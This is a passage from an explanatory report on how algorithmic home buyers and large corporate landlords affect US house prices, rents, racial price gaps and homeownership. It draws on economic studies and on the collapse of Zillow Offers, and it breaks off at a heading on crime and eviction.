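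The 2024 draft gives examples of algorithmic investors buying less where property records were poor. Wilson County, near Nashville, counted a room as a bedroom only if it had a certain type of closet, so its records list most houses as having no bedrooms. Algorithmic investors bought heavily in similar places nearby but little in Wilson County, where human investors were very active. Algorithmic investors also bought noticeably fewer houses built before 1978, when the government banned lead paint in homes, because the records don't show which older houses contain it. Human investors' purchases showed no such drop. Algorithmic investors also avoided houses with obvious errors in their records, such as more than 15 bedrooms.

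To test the idea more generally, Raymond used a model trained on sales from before digitisation and sorted houses by the errors in its estimates. Among the houses the model undervalued most, human investors' share of purchases rose by 3.5 percentage points, against an average of about 7%. These houses probably had attractions that the records left out. Human investors' share fell by 1.8 points among the houses the model overvalued most.

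But the evidence that human investors moved towards hard-to-predict houses is weaker than these two figures suggest, because human investors' share also rose by 2 points or more among the houses that the model priced most accurately. The pattern was cleaner in the 2024 draft, where they became half as likely to buy the most predictable houses and almost twice as likely to buy the least predictable. The later version also gives conflicting figures for how the prices of hard-to-predict houses changed, so that effect is uncertain.

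### Higher prices and a smaller racial gap

Three years after a county digitised its records, average sale prices were about 3% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was about 5% for houses with Black or Hispanic sellers and 2% for houses with White sellers. Raymond found no measurable change in counties that digitised but attracted no algorithmic investors, which suggests that the investors' arrival, rather than easier access to records, raised prices.

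A second method in the study's appendix is less conclusive. Algorithmic investors were more likely to enter counties with complete records, so Raymond used the quality of the old records to predict where they would go. This should remove the effect of companies choosing promising markets. The estimated effect of their entry on average prices is 2%, plus or minus about 4 points, which is compatible with a 3% rise and also with none. *Dance with Algorithms* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2023) estimated a similar rise of 4.1% after instant buyers arrived.

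Companies that bought 2% of houses could raise prices by 3%, possibly because they bid on many more houses than they bought. Amherst made about ten offers for each one that a seller accepted. If the other companies did the same, they could have bid on as many as a fifth of the houses for sale, and a family that won one of those houses may have had to pay more for it.

The larger rise for minority sellers narrowed an existing price gap. Raymond compared similar houses in the same census block group, an area of about 700 homes, and inferred sellers' race from their names. Before digitisation, minority sellers received 5.8% less than White sellers, or about $12,000. Afterwards, they received 3.2% less.

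| Buyers | Gap before digitisation | Gap after digitisation |
|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| All buyers, in counties that algorithmic investors entered | 5.8% (all counties) | 2.4% |
| All buyers, in counties that they did not enter | 5.8% (all counties) | 5.2% |
| Owner-occupiers | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Human investors | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Algorithmic investors | Almost no purchases | No measurable gap |

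Algorithmic investors paid about the same for similar houses whatever the seller's race. They made about 4% of purchases from minority sellers, twice their share of the whole market, but they bought too few houses to close much of the racial gap in sale prices themselves. About 98% of the reduction in the gap came from the kinds of buyers already in the market paying minority sellers relatively more. Owner-occupiers accounted for about 80% of the reduction because they buy most houses.

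Raymond considered two ways the companies could have influenced other buyers. They may have forced rivals to bid higher for the same house, or the prices they paid may have raised the asking prices of similar houses nearby, since estate agents and appraisers rely on recent sales. The second effect should also reach houses whose records were still on paper, but the gap hardly changed among those houses. It narrowed by about 3 points among digitised houses, which the companies could bid on. For owner-occupiers, this suggests that the effect came from competing bids. The estimates for human investors are too imprecise to distinguish the two effects.

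The racial gap in sale prices can narrow without minority sellers being paid much more. *The Impact of iBuying is About More Than Just Racial Disparities* (Slaughter, Brown and Weber, 2024) found that instant buyers in Charlotte narrowed the gap mainly by paying White sellers about $27,000 less than individual buyers did. In Raymond's study, by contrast, prices rose for both groups.

### Whether the algorithms overpaid

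The gap may instead have narrowed because companies mistakenly overpaid for some minority-owned houses. Minority owners have less wealth on average, so they may have spent less on repairs, and some of their houses may have been in worse condition than the records showed. A buyer who walked through a house and found damp would offer less, but a model relying on the records would price it as if it were sound. In that case the original gap would reflect real differences in quality.

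Raymond first matched about 35,000 sales with pictures from Zillow and used an image-recognition model to turn the pictures into numbers that describe a house's appearance. If visible condition explained the gap, the gap should have disappeared between houses that looked alike. In the part of this sample that had sold before digitisation, the gap was 5.9% without the pictures, 5.1% after allowing for the exterior and 5.2% after adding the interior. But the pictures come from houses listed in the summer of 2023, years after the sales. A later owner could have replaced the kitchen, so this test is weak evidence of what buyers saw.

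The second test checked whether the companies made less on houses they bought from minority sellers, as they should have if they had overpaid those sellers. Raymond compared the purchase price with the resale price for about 28,000 resold houses, and with the next tax assessment for a larger group. Raymond reports no significant difference between minority and White sellers in the text, but the estimated margins on houses from minority sellers were higher in every version of the test, by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and several of those differences were statistically significant. This is evidence against overpaying minority sellers in particular. The test cannot rule out that the companies overpaid everyone, because it only compares groups of their own purchases.

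These margins don't account for repair costs, so renovating a house before selling it could have made a bad purchase look better than it was. Raymond found no significant difference in the value of improvements that assessors recorded for the two groups of houses. But that value averaged about $174,000 per house, so it presumably includes the whole building, and a $10,000 repair might not show up in it.

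The behaviour of other buyers is more convincing. Families and local investors, who could visit the houses, also began to pay minority sellers relatively more, which they would have had little reason to do if the houses had been worse than they looked on paper. The 2024 draft also reports that human investors had earned gross margins about 10% higher on houses from minority sellers, as expected if those houses had been underpriced. The companies may have taken the worst houses, which would raise the average price that other buyers paid for the rest, but they bought only about one in 25 of the houses that minority owners sold, so this could explain only a small part of the change.

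### What this means for concentration

Algorithmic investors gained about 2 percentage points of all purchases while human investors' overall share hardly changed, so owner-occupiers must have bought roughly two fewer houses in every hundred sold. If one house in 20 sells each year, buying 2% of those would give the companies 0.1% of all houses a year, or 1% after ten years if they resold none. GAO estimated that the largest landlords owned between less than 1% and 3% of all single-family homes in six metropolitan areas in 2024, which is the same order of magnitude. The companies' share of purchases levelled off after an early peak, so the study gives no sign that their buying speeds up as they grow.

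Among investors, the change was much larger. Algorithmic investors bought an average of 454 houses a year each, while human investors bought 1.4. When 35 companies make a fifth of investors' purchases, rental houses end up with far fewer owners than if thousands of local landlords had bought them. In the 2024 draft, Raymond estimated that digitisation made the average investor 23% larger and doubled the number of areas where it bought.

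These companies also had easier access to capital than local landlords, and Fields notes that algorithmic offers by corporate landlords arrived together with a major wave of new investment. No company in Raymond's sample switched from judgment to software during the study, so she could not compare the same company before and after a switch. Digitisation shows that software affected where well-funded companies bought, but not how much a poorly funded company with the same software would have bought.

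Redbrick Partners is the one example of a company with money but no such software. According to the 2024 draft, it tried in the early 2000s to build a large portfolio of houses, using staff to find and judge them. It reached about 1,000 houses in four years, found them too costly to buy and manage, and left the business in 2006. One company's failure just before a housing crash is weak evidence, but it fits the view that money alone was not enough. Most likely, software made scattered houses worth buying for investors who already had access to capital, and that capital determined how many they could buy.

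Competition seems to have passed part of the gain to sellers. Raymond reports that prices dipped slightly in the first year after digitisation, which may mean the first companies to arrive found bargains. Prices were higher by the third year, leaving the companies less profit to spend on more houses.

Existing owners gained from the higher prices. A 3% rise on the average house in the study is worth about $6,200. Raymond equates the 5% rise for minority owners with 38% of the median Black household's wealth and 25% of the median Hispanic household's. Those medians include renters, who own no house, so the gain would be a smaller share of a typical homeowner's wealth. Owners who sell and buy again nearby also pay the higher price, and first-time buyers must borrow more or save a larger deposit. Higher prices could therefore help Black and Hispanic sellers while making it harder for Black and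 Hispanic renters to buy.

Raymond doesn't measure homeownership rates, rents or evictions, so the study can't show how many families stopped looking for a house or what happened to tenants after a company became their landlord. In the 2024 draft, Raymond notes that large companies may use automated screening to choose tenants, whereas small landlords often choose them personally, but leaves the consequences for later research. An does look at homeownership in *I studied 1 million home sales in metro Atlanta*. An reports that large investors tended to buy in lower-income suburbs where most residents were not White, and made it harder for middle-class families of colour to buy there.

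## Why algorithmic buyers sometimes overpay

A homeowner usually knows things about the house that no county record contains, such as a basement that floods every spring. If a company's model doesn't account for the flooding, its offer will be too high and the owner will be glad to accept. The owner of an unusually good house next door will refuse the same offer. Sellers therefore accept more often when their house is worth less than the model estimates, which economists call adverse selection.

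### An example of adverse selection

Suppose a company's model values a group of similar-looking houses at $300,000 each. Their true values are spread evenly from $280,000 to $320,000, so the model is right on average, but each seller knows what their own house is worth. If the company offers $300,000 for every house, only owners of houses worth $300,000 or less accept. Those houses are worth $290,000 on average, so the company loses an average of $10,000 per house. If it cuts the offer to $290,000, owners of houses worth more than that also refuse. The remaining houses are worth $285,000 on average, so the company still loses an average of $5,000 per house. It loses money on average at any offer above $280,000.

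Now suppose that sellers will accept $15,000 less than their house is worth in return for a quick and certain sale. An offer of $295,000 attracts every house worth up to $310,000, which is three-quarters of them. These are worth $295,000 on average, so the company breaks even, and a slightly lower offer would earn it a profit. As long as some sellers still refuse, the general rule is:

break-even offer = lowest true value + quick-sale discount − (2 × cost of holding and reselling a house)

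The company has to cut its offer by $10,000 to recover a $5,000 cost, because the owners of the best houses it would have bought turn down the lower offer. Each dollar it cuts lowers the average value of the houses it still buys by 50 cents.

| Situation | Break-even offer | Sellers who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers accept $15,000 less for a quick sale | $295,000 | 75% |
| The same, but each house costs $5,000 to hold and resell | $285,000 | 50% |
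| The same as the first row, but true values run from $260,000 to $340,000 | $275,000 | 37.5% |
| Sellers accept only $5,000 less, because houses are selling fast anyway | $285,000 | 25% |

Better software estimates a property's true value more precisely, which lets a company offer more and buy more. But it doesn't change how large a discount sellers will accept for a quick sale.

A buyer can also overpay when the seller knows nothing that the buyer doesn't. If several companies make offers on the same listed house, the highest often comes from the company whose model overestimated the price the most, a problem called the winner's curse. Landlords such as Amherst limit both risks by inspecting a house before they complete the purchase. Instant buyers have less time to inspect because they promise a fast sale.

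### What instant buyers paid and which houses they chose

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studies how instant buyers cope with adverse selection, using deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The deeds cover nearly 900,000 sales, including about 6,000 purchases by Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin. In Phoenix, these companies' share of sales rose from about 1% in 2015 to 6% in 2018. It reached 2% to 4% in the other markets.

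Instant buyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar houses in the same zip code and quarter, a difference of about $9,000 on an average house. They typically resold after about 100 days, for 1.6% more than other sellers received. This gave them a combined gross spread of about 5%, which had to cover staff, loans, repairs and property taxes. They also charged sellers a fee of 6.5% to 7.5%, while an estate agent would have charged 6% or less. A quick sale therefore cost the owner roughly 4% to 5% of the price, or $12,000 to $15,000 on a $300,000 house. In return, the owner avoided an average wait of 91 days for a buyer.

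Buchak and colleagues think it unlikely that the companies paid less just because their houses were worse than the records showed. The companies resold the houses at a premium within months, and their listings mentioned renovations less often than other sellers' listings did.

The researchers identified hard-to-price houses by building a simple pricing model on sales from 2006 to 2012, before instant buyers existed, and recording where it made large errors. Houses on large plots were among the hardest, perhaps because the value of spare land depends on what someone could build there. From 2013 onwards, instant buyers bought nothing in the hardest quarter of houses, even in areas where they were active. They also avoided houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. Among the houses they did buy, those that were harder to price earned lower returns, as would be expected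 if owners were selling them the bad ones. Raymond similarly found that human investors bought more of the houses whose attractions a model had missed.

The owners who most need a quick sale, because their house is unusual or their local market is slow, are the least likely to get an offer from an instant buyer.

### How far instant buying could spread

Buchak and colleagues built a model of a housing market to estimate how much each obstacle matters. Owners who want to move can list their house and wait, or sell to an instant buyer at a discount, and some are in more of a hurry than others. Each owner knows whether the house needs a repair, but the company has only imperfect information. An empty house can develop a problem, such as a leaking roof, that nobody notices for a while. The researchers adjusted the model until it matched the 2018 data, including the companies' 5% share of sales,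 and then changed one feature at a time.

| Change in the model (2022 revision) | Instant buyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| None: purchases close in 15 days | about 5% |
| Closing takes 10 days longer | under 1% |
| Closing takes 90 days | about 0% |
| The company cannot tell which houses need repairs | just over 1% |
| The company can rent out houses until they sell | about 14% |
| Listed houses sell in about 30 days instead of 90 | close to 0% |

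Speed and accuracy both matter in this model, which may explain why few companies bought and resold houses in this way before pricing software existed. A well-funded company could buy slowly after careful inspections, or quickly with little information, but neither approach would attract many sellers at a profitable price.

The model's results on what holds instant buyers back changed between drafts. In the December 2020 draft by Buchak and colleagues, a perfect valuation model raised instant buyers' share from 5% to 20%, and letting the empty houses made almost no difference. In the 2022 revision, letting the houses nearly tripled the share. The revised introduction still gives 20% as the limit with perfect technology, but the revision also estimates that the companies' hidden repair bills are only about $1,490 a house and that they rarely misjudge which houses need repairs, which would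 leave little for better software to fix. The estimated effect on house prices also reversed, from a 4.7% decrease in the first draft to a 0.8% increase in the revision, yet both drafts reported that local price data supported the model. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, but both drafts found that instant buyers would remain a minority of the market.

Tomasz Piskorski, who wrote the paper with Buchak and others, says in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value is enough to make instant buyers' market share collapse. Raymond's model had an average error of 10% even in its own county. The two measures may not be comparable, but an error as small as 5% looks hard to achieve outside estates of near-identical houses. The paper's latest abstract contrasts houses with cars, which dealers have long bought and resold in large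 numbers. Cars are more alike, and a dealer can move one to a town where it will sell.

A company that rents out its houses has fewer of these problems than one that resells them. A landlord still pays for a cracked foundation it missed, but it collects rent once a tenant moves in, does not need to find a new buyer within months and can spread the cost of a bad purchase over years. The limits on instant buyers are therefore a poor guide to how many houses landlords could buy.

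### The end of Zillow Offers

Zillow, best known for its listings site and free price estimates, had money and a great deal of housing data when it began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, and it lost about $304 million on the programme, according to Michigan Public (2021). In October it stopped making new offers and blamed a shortage of labour. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff.

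Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said in the announcement that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow, 2021). ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported that the company had found it too hard to predict prices six months ahead and thought a larger business would need too much capital.

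Unlike adverse selection, a wrong forecast causes overpayment whatever condition the houses are in. If a company expects prices to rise by 5% in six months and they stay flat, it overpays for every house it buys. Buying thousands of houses in many cities spreads the risk of hidden defects but gives much less protection against a mistake about the whole market.

Buchak and colleagues argue that adverse selection was also likely to be severe. In June 2021, the typical listed house found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Owners who could sell that quickly had little reason to accept a discount, so those who still chose an instant buyer were more likely to own a house that the company had overvalued. In the worked example, if sellers' discount for speed falls from $15,000 to $5,000 and the company keeps offering $295,000, it loses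 $5,000 a house. The researchers' model implies that instant buyers should have bought less in such a market, and Zillow's rivals appear to have cut their purchases in late 2021. But the researchers decline to say why Zillow kept expanding, and they offered the adverse selection explanation after the event.

The published figures can't show how much each problem contributed. The forecast probably caused more of the sudden loss, because the average condition of American houses cannot have changed much between spring and autumn. But the mix of owners who accepted Zillow's offers could have changed.

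When Zillow closed its house-flipping business, it owned about 9,800 houses, had agreed to buy another 8,200, and expected to sell them at a loss of 5% to 7%, according to Fox Business' *Zillow sells homes, shutting down its house-flipping business*. RISMedia (2021) put the expected write-downs at about $550 million over two quarters. Piskorski's article puts the total loss at nearly $900 million, and Communications of the ACM's *iBuyers, AI, and Real Estate* puts it at $1 billion. These estimates may be higher because they include running costs or earlier losses.

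Large landlords bought many of the houses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 of them to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. In the weeks around the closure, it sold houses to rental companies tied to Cerberus and KKR, and to Tricon, according to Bloomberg's *Zillow’s Home Sales Fatten Inventory for Wall Street Landlords* (2021). Pretium first agreed to buy about 2,000 houses in bulk across 20 markets. By February 2022 it had bought some 800 more for around $300 million and agreed to buy another 400, according to Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Selling Off more Houses to Controversial Institutional Investor, Reports* (2022). Barton told shareholders that month that the sales were going faster than expected and on better terms, so Zillow seems to have overestimated its losses.

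Fox Business reported that Pretium paid the market price for the first 2,000 houses. If so, most of the money Zillow lost went to the families who had sold to it, not to Pretium through a discount. Although Zillow's software lost the company money, it still helped move houses to a large landlord.

### Opendoor after Zillow's exit

Redfin closed its own instant-buying programme in 2022. Opendoor, the largest instant buyer in Buchak and colleagues' data, continued, but Piskorski's article, written in or after mid-2025, describes its profit margins as persistently negative, generally between −5% and −15% of revenue. An instant buyer's revenue is mostly the full price of the houses it resells, so a margin of −5% is a loss of about $15,000 on a $300,000 house, even after counting fees and any gain on resale. Piskorski adds that companies such as Amazon also took years to become profitable.

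Piskorski expects generative AI to help property companies with searches, customer service and paperwork. That could reduce Opendoor's staff costs, which matter a great deal because its margins are thin, but these uses would not by themselves reveal a noisy neighbour or a damp wall. AI that could assess a house from a seller's video might do more to prevent overpaying, because it would narrow the gap between what the owner and the company know about the house.

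### Prices paid to Black and White sellers

A company that values houses mainly from records might treat sellers of different races more equally than a buyer who meets them, or it might repeat old discrimination that is built into past prices. Slaughter and colleagues tested this in Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte. They used every instant-buyer deal from January 2018 to October 2023 and a random 30% of the county's other property transfers, about 50,000 in all. They took sellers' self-reported race from voter records.

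Individual buyers paid a median of $385,000 to White sellers and $260,000 to Black sellers, while instant buyers paid $302,500 and $256,000. Much of the difference reflects the houses, since those that White owners sold were larger on average. After adjusting for more than 50 features of the house and neighbourhood, the researchers found that individuals paid White sellers about $36,000 more than Black sellers for an equivalent house. Instant buyers paid White sellers about $4,400 more, with a margin of error that includes zero.

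Instant buyers paid Black sellers about $4,400 more than individual buyers did, a difference within the margin of error. The gap between Black and White sellers narrowed almost entirely because instant buyers paid White sellers $27,000 less than individuals did. Slaughter and colleagues conclude that the companies spread a disadvantage to White sellers instead of removing it for Black sellers.

The size of that discount is doubtful. It is almost 9% of the county's median sale price, well above the 3.6% that Buchak and colleagues found in other cities. Instant buyers rarely buy expensive houses, which may make their offers look too low in a model that adds or subtracts a fixed number of dollars for each feature. When the researchers adjusted for the county's official valuation of each house instead, the racial gap among individual buyers fell from $36,000 to about $14,000. With that adjustment,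 instant buyers paid Black sellers about $2,200 more than White sellers, again within the margin of error. The gap was much smaller among instant buyers under both methods.

Why individual buyers paid Black sellers less is harder to establish. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that more Black owners may have been selling in financial distress, which would lower the prices they got from individuals even if no buyer discriminated. Individual buyers may also have seen defects that the records missed. Slaughter and colleagues had no data on repair costs or on what the companies earned from each house, so they could not check for unrecorded defects as Raymond did using resale margins.

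### Houses resold to landlords

Slaughter and colleagues also followed each house to its next owner. Institutions ended up with 25% of the houses that passed through an instant buyer, compared with about 15% of those that owners sold directly. Part of the difference arises because instant buyers bought more from Black owners, whose houses more often went to institutions even when sold directly. Among houses that Black owners sold, institutions ended up with 36% of those that went through an instant buyer and 33% of those sold directly. For White owners, the shares were 17% and 9%.

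After adjusting for the house and neighbourhood, the researchers found that going through an instant buyer had no measurable effect on the chance of institutional ownership for Black sellers' houses. For a typical house with a White seller, it raised that chance from 24% to 31%, or from 11% to 16% when they used official valuations. They counted limited liability companies and partnerships as institutions, so some of these buyers may have been local landlords with a few houses.

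The overall effect on ownership was small. Instant buyers had a little over 8% of the Charlotte market in 2021, so even if they caused the whole 10-point difference in resales, they shifted fewer than one in every hundred houses sold that year from individual to institutional buyers. The effect could be larger in the neighbourhoods of newer, similar houses that instant buyers prefer, since large landlords look for the same kind of house.

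## What large landlords do to prices, rents and homeownership

Coven (2024), in *The Impact of Institutional Investors on Homeownership and Neighborhood Access*, tracked seven of the largest landlords. Between 2012 and 2019, house prices in the areas where they bought most rose by up to 40% more than in the rest of the United States, and rents rose by up to 10% more. The landlords did not necessarily cause these larger increases, because they look for places where they expect prices and rents to rise. Raymond used county records to avoid this problem.

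When Invitation Homes went public, it told investors that it had picked markets where it expected "strong population, household formation and employment growth" and little new building. The number of households then grew unusually fast where large landlords bought. The companies also favoured areas with many foreclosures, where prices had fallen far and had the most room to recover. Some of the growth in these areas would have happened without the landlords.

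Large landlords avoid cities where houses cost a lot relative to rents. If prices in those cities climb for other reasons, a comparison between cities can make investors look harmless even if they raise prices wherever they buy. This problem may have affected the Progressive Policy Institute's comparison of 19 metropolitan areas, which found no correlation between investors' share of homes and price growth and concluded that investors were not driving prices. Economists have therefore looked for purchases and mergers that had little to do with local growth, or have modelled a housing market with and without the companies.

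### Two opposing effects in one neighbourhood

Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 houses. Owners live in 800 of them and small landlords let the other 200. A company buys 30 houses from owners who live in them and 10 from small landlords, and lets all 40. Owners now live in 770 houses, and 230 are rentals. The number of owner-occupied houses has fallen by 3.75%, while the number of rentals has grown by 15%. The percentages differ because there were fewer rentals to begin with.

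Suppose also that house prices rise by 1.5% for each 1% of homes that owners lose, and that rents fall by 0.3% for each 1% of rentals added. A study of Atlanta, described below, implies ratios close to these. A $300,000 house then costs about $317,000, and a rent of $2,000 a month falls to about $1,910.

The company also gains some market power, the ability to charge more without losing too many customers. A landlord with one house who asks too much loses the tenant to another landlord. The company owns 40 of the 230 rentals, so about one in six of the tenants who turn down one of its houses over the rent may rent another from it. It can therefore ask for more. If this raises the average rent by about 2.5%, tenants pay $1,960 instead of $1,910.

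| | Before | After the purchases | After the purchases, with market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes that owners live in | 800 | 770 | 770 |
| Rentals | 200 | 230 | 230 |
| House price | $300,000 | $317,000 | $317,000 |
| Monthly rent | $2,000 | $1,910 | $1,960 |

A tenant in this neighbourhood saves $480 a year in rent, and an owner who sells and moves away gains $17,000. But a tenant who wants to buy a house there with a 10% deposit has to save another $1,700, about three and a half years of the rent savings, and borrow about $15,000 more.

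The example leaves out how other people react. Higher prices encourage builders to build and small landlords to sell, and some of those houses will go to families. How many homes families lose depends mostly on how strongly builders and small landlords react.

### How many homes buyers lose

Coven used a structural model, which is a set of equations for how each group in a market behaves, to estimate how households, small landlords and builders react to large landlords' purchases. In the model, households choose an area and whether to own or rent, small landlords keep or sell their houses, and builders build more when prices rise. Large landlords buy where they expect the most profit, taking into account that their purchases will raise prices and lower rents. Coven fitted the equations to census surveys, property records and the costs that two large landlords publish, then used them to compare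 Georgia after 2012 with and without three large landlords.

For every 100 houses the companies bought, builders added 35, small landlords sold 42, and the number of owner-occupied homes fell by 23. Rentals rose by 58, the companies' 100 minus the 42 that small landlords sold. Coven's web page, *Yours Truly*, gives similar figures from a newer version of the paper, with 50 more rentals and 22 fewer owner-occupied homes. In the model, the companies bought about 20,000 houses in Georgia, which would mean roughly 4,600 fewer owner-occupied homes and 11,600 more rentals across the state.

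For concentration of ownership, the 42 houses matter more than the 23. Most of the change in Coven's model is among landlords, with rentals owned by three companies replacing rentals owned by many small landlords. Property records show a shift in the same direction. Between late 2016 and early 2021, for every 100 houses that the large companies gained in a census tract, other landlords' holdings fell by 53 to 69. Of 17,000 houses that the companies bought from 2017 to 2021, 44% came from owner-occupiers.

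Prices rose by about 1.9% for each 1% of an area's homes that the companies bought. In the tenth of areas where they bought most, their purchases raised prices by 7.4% (about $22,000 on a $300,000 house), roughly a fifth of the total increase. In most other areas, nearly all of the growth would have happened without them. When Coven ran the model with no new construction, the companies' effect on prices was 2.8 times as large, so the same purchases would hurt buyers more where land is scarce or planning rules are strict.

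Some of the model's inputs are guesses. Coven assumed that large landlords wanted a return of 16%, partly because that figure made the predicted number of purchases match the real one. The model also could not explain why so many small landlords stay in business when some of them lose money, so Coven added a correction to make the numbers fit. If small landlords are more attached to their houses than the model assumes, fewer of them would sell when prices rise, and more of the houses that companies buy would otherwise have gone to families.

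Gorback, Qian and Zhu (2025), in *The Impact of Institutional Owners on Housing Markets*, reached a similar conclusion about prices using deeds from 2010 to 2022 and a different method. They used an instrumental variable, something that draws landlords to a place without affecting prices there in any other way. Theirs combined the type of house that these companies prefer with the falling cost of managing scattered houses. If one place has a share of company landlords one standard deviation higher than another (a typical gap between places), its prices are 1.58 percentage points higher and its homeownership rate is 0.53 percentage points lower. They found no effect on rents.

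*Single-Family REITs and Local Housing Markets* (Giacoletti, Heimer and colleagues, 2025), a study of landlords listed on the stock market, has the most reassuring results for buyers. Prices rose modestly where these companies grew, but the total supply of housing also grew, and the number of homes owned by individuals rose at a similar rate. Mortgage approval rates and borrowers' credit records did not change. The paper concludes that the companies have had a limited effect on access to homeownership. However, mortgage data cover only people who applied for a loan, so they would leave out a family that gave up after being outbid several times.

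Companies may also win houses by paying more. Chang (2024) found in *Diversifying the Suburbs* that corporate landlords pay 9% above the usual price for owner-occupied homes. Other cash buyers get a discount, so this premium is hard to explain unless the companies choose houses that are better than their records show or offer extra to secure the ones they want. In either case, they need some way to recover the premium.

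### Whether tenants pay more or less

Large landlords' effect on rents is harder to predict than their effect on prices, because the rentals they add push rents down while their market power pushes rents up. In *Market Power and the Welfare Effects of Institutional Landlords*, Barbieri and Dobbels (2025) tried to measure these two effects separately in metropolitan Atlanta, where large landlords own about a quarter of single-family rentals.

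Barbieri and Dobbels collected every Zillow listing for a single-family house each day, covering rentals from May 2023 to May 2024 and houses for sale from April to September 2024. The listings showed asking prices and how many people viewed each page or contacted the landlord. They traced the subsidiaries named in tax records to their parent companies to find out which landlords were setting rents for many houses at once. To measure how sensitive tenants were to price, they studied the days around each change in asking rent and found that a 1% cut brought about 8% more enquiries. They then built a model of the market and used it to simulate different ownership of the companies' 50,000 houses.

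| Who owns the companies' houses | Average monthly rent | Average house price |
|---|---|---|
| The companies (the actual market) | $2,275 | $545,000 |
| Whoever would own them if each house had kept its 2009 use | $2,330 | $519,000 |
| Small landlords | $2,188 | $545,000 |
| Families living in them | $2,379 | $512,000 |

Compared with a market the companies never entered, the additional rentals lowered the average rent by about $140 a month and concentration raised it by $87. Tenants paid $55 a month less, or 2.4%, while buyers paid $26,000 more for a house. In zip codes where large landlords owned around 70% of the rentals, concentration alone raised rents by more than 8%, but rents were still about 5% lower overall.

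Rents in the table are lowest when small landlords own all 50,000 houses, because tenants would then have both the extra supply and the competition. But small landlords may not have wanted to buy and let that many. The model assigns them the houses without accounting for whether they could raise the money.

Barbieri and Dobbels also put the gain to the average renter at $2,856 a year, although rent fell by only $660. The rest is the estimated value of having more houses to choose from, which nobody can observe directly. The median landlord in the model behaves as if an empty day costs $638 more than a day with a tenant, although a day's rent is about $75. The figure is so high because, in the model, asking for more rent delays a letting only slightly, so landlords with a lower cost would charge far more than they do. Barbieri and Dobbels suggest that small landlords are short of cash and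 that managers at large ones are held responsible for empty houses. The model may also be wrong about how quickly tenants go elsewhere, in which case its estimate of market power would be wrong too.

The economist Nathan Miller raised a different objection when he discussed *Market Power and the Welfare Effects of Institutional Landlords* (2026) at a Federal Trade Commission conference. He argued in his slides that movement between renting and owning is central to the effects, and the main model does not allow it. Barbieri and Dobbels had tested an extreme case in which everyone priced out of one market joined the other, which reduced the effect on rents from 2.4% to 2.0% and the effect on house prices from 4.8% to 4.2%. Their model also keeps the number of houses fixed, so it leaves out the new construction that limited the price rise in Coven's model.

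### What happened when landlords merged

Mergers offer a cleaner test of market power because no house switches between owner-occupied and rented. Gurun, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Do Wall Street Landlords Undermine Renters' Welfare?*, studied the three largest mergers of single-family landlords between 2015 and 2017. In neighbourhoods where both merging companies owned houses, the merger removed a competitor. Where only the acquired company owned houses, tenants got a new landlord but the number of competitors stayed the same. They compared how rents changed in the two kinds of neighbourhood, allowing for anything that affected a whole county.

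In the year after a merger, rents rose by 0.51% more in neighbourhoods where the merged company gained more than five houses by combining the two portfolios. On a rent of $2,000 this is about $10 a month. The increase was smaller where rival large landlords also owned houses, which would be expected if market power was the cause. The merged companies also charged more than other landlords in the same neighbourhood, and more houses stood empty.

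Gurun and colleagues found that the rent increase after a merger depended much more on the acquired company's houses in neighbourhoods where both companies owned houses than on its houses elsewhere. If rents had risen because companies bought rivals in places where they expected increases, rents should have risen wherever the acquired company had many houses, whether or not the buyer had any nearby.

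Coven simulated a merger that reduced the number of large landlords from four to three and found that rents rose by a median of 0.8% where they overlapped. Barbieri and Dobbels attribute a larger effect, 3.7%, to concentration, but they compare today's landlords with a market that has no large landlords, so the estimates are consistent.

In 2019 Blackstone, which had founded Invitation Homes, said the company had "virtually no ability to impact broader rent trends" in its communities (quoted in Austin, *Keeping Up with the Blackstones*, 2024). Blackstone pointed to its tiny share of the country's houses. The Sling, a competition policy website, rejects that kind of comparison because families don't search the whole country for a house to rent. The merger results support The Sling's argument, although they show only a small effect.

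### Why companies can pay more and charge less

Estimates of large landlords' effects are closer for prices than for rents. Barbieri and Dobbels' figures imply that house prices rise by about 1.2% for each 1% of homes that large landlords own, while Coven estimates 1.9%. Coven also estimates that rents fall by 0.7% for each 1% of single-family rentals that large landlords own. In Atlanta, this would make rents about 17% lower, seven times the fall that Barbieri and Dobbels found there. Gorback and colleagues found no effect on rents. In *The Expansion and Dynamic Equilibrium Effects of Institutional Landlords*, Wang and Zhai (2025) found no clear change in rents where these companies grew, although rentals became more common and individuals bought fewer homes. Large landlords probably raise house prices where they cluster and, overall, either have almost no effect on rents or lower them slightly.

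Miller pointed out that market power alone can't explain why a company pays high prices for houses and charges low rents. The company must also have lower costs than other owners, or believe that it does.

Coven finds that large landlords spend a smaller share of rent than small landlords on property tax, insurance and running costs, because they can appeal tax valuations efficiently and get bulk discounts from insurers and contractors. They also borrow more, and at lower rates. Small landlords' costs per house tend to rise as they expand. Many do the work themselves and have no mortgage, so to expand they must start paying a manager and a lender. By contrast, Invitation Homes' running costs per house did not rise when a merger made its portfolio 64% larger.

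This means that a large landlord can keep growing without becoming less efficient, but it is not evidence that the company becomes more efficient as it grows. Wang and Zhai come closer to saying that growth encourages further growth. In their model, a company's costs fall as it adds houses near the ones it already has, which gives it a reason to buy more houses nearby.

None of these studies measures the effect of software separately. But an individual buyer with an excellent valuation program still wouldn't get the insurance discounts and cheaper loans that large landlords get.

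### Crime and eviction

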